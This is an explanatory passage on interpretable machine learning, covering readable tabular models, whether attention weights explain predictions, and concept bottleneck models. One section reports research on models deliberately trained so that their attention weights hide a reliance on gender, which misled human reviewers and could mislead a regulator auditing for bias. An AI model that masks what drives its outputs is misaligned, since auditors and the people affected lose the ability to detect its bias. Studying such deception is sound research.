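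Elhadri and colleagues try to keep the accuracy of a network while making its last step readable. They train an ordinary network and break its internal values into a larger set of features, few of which are active for any one case. They then search for a rule that describes each feature, such as "unmarried, under 37.5 years old and with fewer than 12 years of education." The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. This design matches or beats the better of the two readable models on six of the seven datasets and comes within 0.001 of it on the seventh. It is also close to XGBoost on most of the datasets.

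But a rule only approximates the feature it describes. The rule above covers 61% of the training cases that strongly activate its feature, and some other rules cover less than a quarter, so a reader who applies the rules by hand won't always get the model's answer. The sums can also be long, averaging 19 active features per case on the credit data and 115 on Covertype.

A different design starts from a tabular foundation model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) fits one linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new applicant, it uses the foundation model's internal representation to find similar past borrowers, then fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on that group. The two formulas add up to a single set of weights, which produces the applicant's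 score.

This method's formula makes the prediction itself, unlike LIME's, so its weights accurately describe the final calculation. Across 386 classification tests, the method trailed the foundation model TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, in 266 of them.

The applicant can check the sum, but Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how her features affected the choice of similar borrowers or the fitted weights. Each applicant gets a different formula, so a regulator would have no single rule to examine. Part of the accuracy in both designs therefore comes from steps that people can't interpret.

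### What would settle the dispute

Rudin argues that an accurate interpretable model often exists for a given problem, while TabArena measures how well standard programs do on average, so both can be right. The FICO result shows that a black box doesn't always predict better, but the leaderboard shows that methods do differ in accuracy on tables. Rudin writes in her slides that for tabular data most methods "are equally accurate, including sparse models." This is roughly true of EBMs and boosted trees if a few percent of the error doesn't matter, but not of linear models on TabArena, or of any standard interpretable model compared with the newest foundation models.

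TabArena also can't test Rudin's argument about the grid project, because its tables are fixed. A fair test, which none of the benchmarks above provides, would give two teams the same raw records and the same number of weeks. One team would have to deliver an interpretable model, and the other could deliver any model. Both could question the people who collected the data and rebuild the features as often as they liked. If the second team's black boxes were still regularly more accurate, the trade-off would be real in the setting Rudin cares about.

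The measured loss in accuracy also depends on what counts as interpretable. It will be smaller if the definition includes very large trees or a new formula for every applicant.

### When a small gain matters

For a lender with 10,000 applicants a year, one extra percentage point of accuracy means 100 more correct decisions. If each mistake costs $1,000 on average, that is worth $100,000 a year. A lender with a million applicants would gain $10 million a year, which could pay for a lot of work checking a black box.

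However, a better benchmark score doesn't always change decisions. If a new model lowers an applicant's estimated risk of default from 12% to 9% and the lender refuses only people above 20%, she gets the loan either way. The improvement matters if the lender uses the estimate to set her interest rate.

A small lead may also disappear in use. TabArena includes only datasets that suit a random split into training and test rows, but a lender trains on past borrowers and predicts for future ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tests on later dates and on new groups of people. In the results that Cheng and colleagues reprint, LightGBM leads linear models by 242 Elo points, compared with 423 on TabArena, so its expected share of wins against them is 80% rather than 92%. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that simple models cope better with change,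 but it suggests that the gap on one benchmark is a poor guide to the gap elsewhere.

The lender can measure the accuracy gap on its own data by training a black box and several interpretable models, then testing them all on its most recent borrowers. Rudin accepts using black boxes to find out what level of performance is possible. If the gap is large, the interpretable models may lack a feature or interaction that the lender can find and add.

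## Attention weights as a window into a network

Many deep networks use attention, a weighted average in which each part of the input, such as a word, receives a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. These weights look readable, and people often display them as highlights on a text and treat the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction. The weights are part of the network's own computation, whereas SHAP and gradient methods produce an explanation afterwards. But later steps can use the average in many ways, so a large weight may not have a large effect on the prediction.

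### Queries, keys and values

Researchers first used attention in machine translation, where a single list of numbers was a poor summary of a whole sentence. With attention, the network computes a new weighted average of the source words for each word of the translation.

Suppose the lender's network reads a clerk's note about the applicant: "Payments late, apologized." It represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and computes attention as follows:

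1. Multiply each word's vector by one table of learned numbers to get its key, and by another to get its value. The keys help determine the weights, and the values are what the network averages.
2. Take another vector, the query. A simple classifier uses the same learned query for every text, while a question-answering network can compute the query from the question.
3. Score each word by multiplying its key by the query, number by number, and adding the products. With a query of (2, 1) and keys of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the scores are 2, 1 and 0.
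4. Convert the scores to weights with the softmax function, which divides e^score for each word by the sum of e^score over all the words. Here 7.39, 2.72 and 1 add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
5. Multiply each value by its weight and add the results.

For simplicity, suppose that the rest of the network turns this sum directly into a change in the log-odds of default. With an attention weight of 1, the three values would change the log-odds by 0.1, 2.0 and −0.5 respectively.

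| Word | Effect at full weight | Weight | Contribution | Alternative weight | Alternative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | +0.1 | 0.67 | +0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | +2.0 | 0.24 | +0.48 | 0.40 | +0.80 |
| Apologized | −0.5 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Total | | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |

Highlighting the note by attention weight would emphasize "payments," although "late" contributes almost the entire increase in predicted risk. It also wouldn't show that "apologized" lowers the risk. The alternative weights give "payments" a weight of zero and still produce the same output. Even with three words, many sets of weights add up to 1 and produce a total of 0.50. In a film review of 179 words, the weights can vary in far more ways without changing the output.

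### Models built to be read through their weights

Some designers have tried to avoid these problems by keeping the rest of the network simple. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that predicts heart failure from a patient's medical visits. Each visit is a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The network gives each code a vector and adds these up to get a vector for the visit. Two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information from each step to the next, then go through the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces an attention weight for each visit, and the other produces a multiplier between −1 and 1 for each number in each visit's vector.

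The prediction depends on a weighted sum of these vectors, so a reader can split it into one contribution per code:

contribution = visit weight × sum of (output weight × multiplier × number in the code's vector)

Suppose a visit has a weight of 0.4, and a diagnosis from that visit has the vector (1.0, 0.5). With multipliers of 0.5 and −0.2 and output weights of 2 and 1, the diagnosis contributes 0.4 × (1.0 − 0.1) = +0.36. If the first multiplier were −0.5 and the visit weight stayed the same, the diagnosis would contribute −0.44. Choi and colleagues point out that the visit weight alone shows which visit was influential but not why.

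They tested RETAIN on the records of 263,683 patients, covering 14.4 million visits, and reported that it was about as accurate as ordinary recurrent networks and significantly more accurate than traditional models. The contributions add up exactly, but they are calculated with the visit weights and multipliers held fixed. If a doctor deleted the diagnosis from the record, the recurrent networks would recalculate both, and the prediction might change by much more or less than 0.36. The formulas from foundation models in the previous section have the same weakness.

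TabNet, which researchers at Google introduced in 2019, applies attention to the columns of a table. It predicts in several steps and computes a weight for every feature at each step. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so TabNet uses a related function, sparsemax, which often does. If debt has a weight of zero at some step, the calculation at that step leaves it out. A reader can add up the weights over the steps to see which features the model used for an applicant. But TabNet computes the weights from all the features, so debt can still influence the prediction by changing the other features' weights.

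The Temporal Fusion Transformer, also from 2019, forecasts quantities such as electricity demand. It assigns one set of weights to the input variables and another to earlier points in time. Networks usually run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own values, so an average of the heads' weights has no exact meaning. In this model the heads share their values, so the average weight on each past moment is the weight the network applies. A forecaster can use these averages to check, for example, whether the model draws on the same hour of the previous day. The variable weights don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the forecast.

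### Jain and Wallace's tests

By 2019, many papers on language models claimed that attention made predictions interpretable. Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substantially different weights should lead to different predictions.

They used ten English datasets covering sentiment, news topics, hospital notes, questions about texts, and whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions before attention is applied, so the vector at each word's position can contain information from the entire text. For comparison, they trained a simple network that processes every word separately.

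One importance measure was the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes as a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Another was leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting the word. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 68% of pairs.

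| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Words processed separately, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

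The ranges cover the two labels in each classification task. Attention agreed only weakly with either measure in the BiLSTM, but it agreed much better with the gradient in the network that processed words separately. This suggests that the main problem is that the BiLSTM mixes words before attention is applied. A highlight on "waste" in a film review marks the vector at that position, which may also contain information about the words around it.

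Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a perfect standard for word importance, and long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. They doubt that noise explains attention's weak agreement with these measures, because the two usually agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

One experiment tested whether different weights change predictions by shuffling the weights among the words 100 times while keeping the trained network and its word vectors fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste," but shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Shuffling also had little effect on the output for many other reviews, even when one word had a very large weight.

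They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In the same review, the adversarial weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste," and the output stayed at 0.01 (on a scale where 0 is negative). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. Many of the adversarial sets came close to that maximum.

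The diabetes task was an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in the notes were strong evidence by themselves. So attention can matter a lot for some of a network's predictions and very little for others.

### Removing the highest-weighted inputs

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights show which vectors matter to the final steps of the network, regardless of whether each position still represents its original word. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the final steps.

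Their datasets were Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp sorted by rating. In the main model, the last attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. Removing the top-weighted sentence changed the predicted label in roughly 9% to 14% of cases, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the label.

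A sentence can be relevant even if removing it leaves the label unchanged. If three sentences in a question all mention football, the network can still classify the question as "sports" after any one of them is removed. Serrano and Smith therefore removed inputs one after another, in order of weight, until the label changed. A good ranking of importance should change the label after few removals. They compared the attention order with a random order, one based on gradients, and one based on the gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

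Attention generally did better than the random order but often much worse than gradients. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order beat the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. When attention covered individual words, the network sometimes kept its original answer until almost all the weights were removed, so the words with the largest weights were not decisive.

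The amount of mixing again made a large difference. Labels changed much sooner in models that combined each word only with its close neighbors, and sooner still in models with no mixing. In the unmixed models, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients or better, although multiplying the two often worked better than attention alone. The gradient order may not be the best possible, since a smaller set of inputs than any of these methods found might change the label. But comparing the two orders is enough to show that the attention order is often poor.

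### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the adversarial weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights and chose new ones separately for each text. They therefore never showed that a trained model would produce such weights. Finding another combination that gives the same answer is also unsurprising when there are 179 weights and one output.

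Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training BiLSTMs that gave every position the same weight. This lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news. Researchers can learn little about attention in general by shuffling weights that hardly affect accuracy, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news and sports tasks.

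They also trained eight copies of the model that differed only in their random starting values. The copies produced similar weights on short film reviews, but their weights varied a lot on hospital notes for patients without diabetes. This makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found on those notes less striking. The highlights on such a note may also depend on the random starting values, which have nothing to do with the patient.

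Another test gave attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. If the weights indicate which words are useful, they should help this network too. The scores below are F1 scores.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
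| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The last row comes from a complete second model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original's predictions while using different weights. The second model's weights were much less useful to the simple network, except on anemia.

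This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on informative words. It is weaker evidence about why the BiLSTM made a given prediction, because a word can be informative about the label without being the one the network relied on. The trained adversaries also support part of Jain and Wallace's argument. On each of the four tasks, one adversary matched the original F1 score to within 0.01 or beat it, while its weights diverged from the original weights by at least 0.4 on average. Two complete trained models can therefore predict about equally well and highlight quite different words, though this was harder to achieve than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search suggested.

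Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what people want from an explanation. If they want a plausible account, a second possible account doesn't make the first one false, and only a study with human readers can show whether it is convincing. If they want the one faithful account of how inputs led to the output, the adversarial attention weights give them reason to worry. Jain and Wallace had asked for a faithful explanation, so the dispute was partly about the definition of "explanation". Their results on mixing and on correlation with other measures don't depend on that definition.

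### Weights that hide what a model uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) asked whether someone could deliberately train a model whose attention weights hide which inputs it relies on. In one task, models used short biographies to classify physicians as surgeons or non-surgeons. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so gender helped predict the answer. In another task, models judged the sentiment of a film review that was followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia.

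The table gives each model's accuracy without the useful words, then its accuracy and the share of attention on those words before and after the manipulation. BERT is a transformer, the type of network that the next part describes.

| Task and model | Words removed | Ordinary model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4%, attention 50.3% | 96.7%, attention below 0.01% |
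| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2%, attention 13.9% | 97.2%, attention below 0.001% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9%, attention 77.7% | 61.0%, attention 0.07% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8%, attention 59.0% | 90.6%, attention below 0.001% |

BERT kept nearly all its accuracy while giving almost no attention to the review, even though it could do no better than chance when the review was removed. The BiLSTM lost a lot of accuracy on this task, perhaps because it was too small to predict accurately while keeping its attention off the review. On the other tasks, most models lost little or no accuracy.

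Information from the pronouns reached the output in different ways depending on the model. Pruthi and colleagues trained a BiLSTM that identified gender from pronouns, then set its attention on the pronouns to zero. The model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly because it had already copied the information to other positions. A simpler model that did not mix information between positions fell to about 50% in the same test. It had compensated for the small attention weights on pronouns by making their vectors larger.

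Pruthi and colleagues then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students. When the highlights came from ordinary attention weights, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they came from manipulated weights, the students judged that gender had influenced none, although both models relied on gender and were about 96% accurate. The students rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for showing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Three people are too few to estimate how often readers would be misled, but their answers agreed almost perfectly.

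These results show that a small attention weight isn't evidence that a model ignores a word. A regulator who checked the lender's model for bias by looking at the attention on "she" could approve a model that depends on the word. The results don't show that ordinary weights are misleading, because few developers train models to deceive anyone.

### Why transformers are harder to read

A transformer repeats attention in every layer, and each position has its own query. The standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), each head computes 128 × 128 weights, so the model produces about 2.4 million weights. A researcher can usually find a head whose weights fit a preferred explanation, and other heads whose weights don't.

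Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds attention's output at each position to the vector already there. A map of the attention weights covers only the added output. If that output is short compared with the existing vector, the vector barely changes, whatever the weights are.

In a transformer, the mixing that caused trouble in the BiLSTM happens again at every layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets," for example, the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key." The model was 96% accurate, but its attention weights were almost uniform in the last three of its six layers. By then many positions probably held similar information, so it made little difference which ones the model averaged.

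### Measuring the size of what attention adds

One way to fix this is to multiply each weight by the transformed value vector and measure the length, or norm, of the result, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) do in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. In the clerk's note, the norms are 0.07, 0.48 and 0.05, so this measure correctly ranks "late" first.

The difference was large in BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads put most of their weight on punctuation and on the separators that mark the boundaries between passages. Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the vectors at these positions tended to be short. For the separators, the weights and the vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so a large weight usually came with a short vector. A head seems to put weight on the separators when it has nothing useful to add. Common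 words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that didn't appear in the weights.

The measure also matched German words to their English translations more accurately than attention weights did. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% with norms and 29.8% with attention weights. An established program designed for the task had an error rate of 21.0%. The test compares the matches with ones made by people, so it shows that the norms carry sensible information about translation, but it doesn't directly test why the network chose a word.

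A norm has no sign, so it can't show that "apologized" lowers the risk. Two vectors with large norms can also cancel each other out if they point in opposite directions. The measure covers one attention layer at a time, so it doesn't trace information back to the original words.

### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema address the last problem with attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer, then accounts for the residual connection by giving half the weight to the position itself:

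A = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity matrix

The identity matrix keeps every position unchanged. Multiplying the A matrices of successive layers sums the contributions along all paths from a position back to each input word.

In an example with two words and two layers, the first layer's position 1 takes 60% from word 1 and 40% from word 2 after the adjustment, while position 2 takes 30% from word 1 and 70% from word 2. In the second layer, the adjustment changes position 1's attention weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.95 and 0.05. Word 2's share of that position is therefore 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 42%. Someone looking only at the second layer's original weights might have thought it was 10%.

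Their other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each word to the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. Attention flow quickly becomes too slow to calculate as texts get longer.

Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with blank-out, which replaces one word at a time with an "unknown" marker and records the change in the output. The table gives average rank correlations on the verb task.

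| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Tracing attention through the layers clearly helps on the verb task, but this success may not carry over to other tasks and models. In DistilBERT, a larger model trained to judge sentiment, the correlation with gradients at the last layer was only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

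Rollout also makes strong simplifications. It assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of each new vector, and it ignores the value vectors and the small networks between attention layers. It also produces only one map per input, so if the lender's transformer read the clerk's note, rollout would give the same highlights for "approve" and "refuse."

In text generators, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the first words are available to every later position and collect extra weight. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to text generators and compared it with its own method, which alters attention and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout's highlights scored 23.1 for precision and AtMan's scored 73.7. The gap is very large, although the comparison comes from AtMan's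 developers, who note that rollout was designed for a different kind of model.

### The dispute since 2024

Researchers still disagree about how much the weights explain. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, because the main arguments rested on experiments. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention as an explanation is wrong. They isolate the parts of the weights that affect the output and call these "efficient attention." In their experiments on four datasets, efficient attention played a causal role in predictions for tasks that depend on context. This answers part of the uniqueness objection, since weights no longer count as different explanations if their differences don't affect the output. But it also means that the raw weights need processing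 before anyone treats them as causes.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of explanation methods, still discusses transformers under the heading "Attention Is Not Enough." It describes rollout as one of two standard methods. The other, relevance propagation, starts with the score for a particular label and divides it among the inputs, working layer by layer through the attention and the networks between attention layers. The parts always add up to the original score, which attention weights alone don't guarantee.

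Several recent methods combine attention with other techniques. *GMAR* (2025) adds gradients to rollout for image models, so that some heads count more than others. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses attention weights to score each group of words, then calculates Shapley values from those scores. It justifies this where the goal is to stay faithful to the network's architecture. That goal is narrower than predicting the effect of deleting a word, because the scores come from the attention weights and not from rerunning the model with words missing.

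Other researchers test attention weights by removing parts of the input. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and gives each sentence an attention weight. The paper removes the highest-weighted sentences and checks whether the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith's results show that such a test should also try removing other sentences, because removing the highest-weighted sentence can affect the prediction more than removing a random one but less than removing some other sentence.

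Recent work makes more limited claims about rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it to study how transformers route information from image patches to the final classifier, and notes that the result doesn't depend on which label the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that terms such as "information flow" refer only to what rollout calculates, not to how the network's internal vectors change.

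### Which questions the weights can answer

Attention weights accurately show which positions a given attention head and layer drew information from, and in what proportions. An engineer can use them to discover that a translation model drew on the wrong part of a sentence, or that a hospital model put most of its weight on a visit from ten years ago. Either finding is a good reason to investigate further.

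If the network has already mixed information from different words, the weights don't show which original words supplied it. The weights also don't show whether a position raised or lowered the score, or whether the prediction would change without it. To find out whether the word "late" led to the applicant's rejection, or whether the model uses gender, the lender has to change the words and rerun the whole model, as with any other black box.

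## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts, such as "striped chest," from an image, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. People can test the model by changing a concept, much as they can change one word of a text and rerun a network. Changing one pixel of a photograph is rarely a useful test.

Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary deep networks were soon more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with a simple way to convert an existing network. The designer picks one layer, gives it one unit per concept, and trains each unit to match people's judgments of its concept.

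### The two parts

The model's prediction for an image x is f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns the image into a list of concept scores, usually between 0 and 1. The label predictor f turns those scores into a label.

Only the label predictor is readable. The concept predictor is usually a deep network, so a birdwatcher can see that "striped chest" has a score of 0.2 but can't follow the computation that produced it. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen et al., 2023) describes everything before the concept scores as "mostly a black box."

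The label predictor is readable only if the designer keeps it simple. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) distinguish whether people can read the function that produces a prediction from whether the prediction depends only on information that people can name. In Koh and colleagues' model for birds, the label predictor is a weighted sum for each species. In their model for knee X-rays, it is a small three-layer network. A radiologist can read the ten concept scores that enter this network but can't see how it combines them into a grade.

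A CBM also can't use information that its concepts leave out. If two species differ only in bill length and no concept describes the bill, the model can't tell them apart. Debot and Marra say that designers often can't find a set of concepts that captures everything the task needs, and that this inevitably reduces accuracy. Some later designs add a side channel that lets extra information bypass the concepts, but part of the prediction then depends on numbers that don't correspond to any named concept.

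### Correcting a concept

Suppose a CBM decides whether a photograph shows a particular species of sparrow, using this invented formula:

log-odds = −1 + 2 × striped chest − 1.5 × plain sides + 1 × white throat

The concept predictor gives one photograph scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. A birdwatcher sees a clearly striped chest in the photograph and changes the first score to 1, which is called an intervention.

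| Term | Score | Contribution | Score after correction | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −1.0 | | −1.0 |
| Striped chest | 0.2 | +0.4 | 1 | +2.0 |
| Plain sides | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| White throat | 0.9 | +0.9 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Log-odds | | −0.6 | | +1.0 |
| Probability | | 35% | | 73% |

With a cutoff of 50%, the label changes from "another species" to "this species." The birdwatcher needed to know what a striped chest looks like, but not which species the bird was. Koh and colleagues think interventions are most useful in cases like this, where people can judge the concepts more easily than the label.

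The correction doesn't change the other scores. A bird with a striped chest may well have striped sides too, but the "plain sides" score stays at 0.6 until someone changes it. Setting it to 0 would raise the log-odds to 1.9 and the probability to 87%.

Like a coefficient, an intervention describes the model, not causes in the world. In Koh and colleagues' example, correcting a wrong swelling score can make a knee model's predicted arthritis grade more accurate, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

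### Three ways to train the two parts

Training a CBM in the original way takes images for which people have recorded both the label and every concept. Koh and colleagues compare three procedures:

- **Independent:** The concept predictor learns to match the recorded concepts. Separately, the label predictor learns to predict the label from the recorded concepts. The two parts meet only when the model is used on new images.
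- **Sequential:** The concept predictor learns in the same way. The label predictor then learns from the concept predictor's scores, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** Both parts learn together, by minimizing

label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The number λ sets how much accurate concepts matter relative to accurate labels. If λ is 1, training can raise the total concept loss by up to 0.05 to lower the label loss by 0.05. If λ is 0.01, it can raise the concept loss by up to 5 for the same reduction. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have one unit per concept. A very large λ gives roughly the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most accurate labels while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same two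 values and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on them.

To see why the choice matters for interventions, suppose the concept predictor is unsure about striped chests and gives about 0.6 to birds with a striped chest and 0.4 to birds without one. In an independent model, the label predictor has learned from recorded values of 0 and 1 and gives the concept a weight of 2. The difference between 0.6 and 0.4 moves the log-odds by only 0.4, so the model makes poor use of a helpful signal. In a sequential model, the label predictor can learn a weight of 10 instead, which restores the full log-odds difference of 2.

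But if a birdwatcher corrects a score from 0.4 to 1, the independent model's log-odds rise by 1.2 and the sequential model's by 6. The sequential model's increase is far too large because its weight of 10 is suited to scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Independent training is therefore better for models that people will correct often, while sequential and joint training are better for models that run without human correction.

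### The bird photographs

Most research on CBMs uses the CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) dataset, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a bird expert recorded the presence or absence of 312 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape. The records are noisy. One worker might call a belly red, while another calls a similar belly rufous (reddish brown).

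Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow received the label "black wings." They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 concepts that many later studies also use.

The vote gives all photographs of a species the same concept labels. A crow with its legs hidden behind a branch still has a label for leg color, and a female has the same labels as a male with different plumage. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these labels with the workers' original records and found that the two agree for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement was about 84% when they counted only the records that workers were most certain about.

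A network can therefore score perfectly on CUB's concepts without examining any of them, for example by recognizing a crow from its overall shape and giving the standard list of crow concepts. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the workers' records for each photograph, without the images. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while CBMs commonly exceed 70% on the same data. They don't treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the records contain errors and an image may show finer detail than a yes or no can capture. But the gap raises the possibility of concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the species beyond what the concept's name means.

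### Accuracy compared with an ordinary network

Koh and colleagues' other dataset contains 36,369 observations of knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study. The task is to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had recorded concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 available concepts because they were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays and made the predictions less accurate.

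In the table below, the knee column gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical size of an error in the grade.

| Model | Knees, error in grade | Birds, wrong species | Birds, wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and two of the three CBMs did slightly better than the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues describe the CBMs as comparable on both tasks, but that is too favorable for the bird task, where the sequential model misidentified about 39% more birds than the ordinary network. Joint training removed most of this difference.

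An ordinary network has no concept scores, so the 9.3% is the error rate of linear formulas that predict each concept from the network's internal values. Roughly one concept label in ten is positive, and a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time, so the low percentages in this column are weak evidence of accuracy. The F1 score is more informative. It averaged 0.92 for the CBMs and 0.77 for the linear formulas.

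Concept labels can also make up for a shortage of images. The sequential knee model matched the ordinary network after training on only about a quarter of the data. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case, in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of d inputs and the label is a noisy linear function of k concepts. Excess error is the part of the error that more training data would remove. With a lot of data, the excess error of an independent CBM, divided by that of an ordinary linear model, is at most

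((k/d) × label noise + concept noise) / (label noise + concept noise)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a label noise variance of 1 and a concept noise variance of 0.1, this is 0.11 / 1.1, or one tenth. The concepts help most when they are few and people can record them more reliably than the label. The calculation assumes that the concepts contain everything the label depends on, which is rarely true of photographs.

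In another experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species always appeared against the same kind of place, such as a forest path, but in the test images they shuffled the places. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the CBMs misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings," so the training images showed it against many backgrounds, and the concept predictor was less likely to rely on any of them. Koh and colleagues caution that other concepts or other changes in the images might not give the same benefit.

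### How much corrections helped

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concept scores with the recorded values. On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on separate data.

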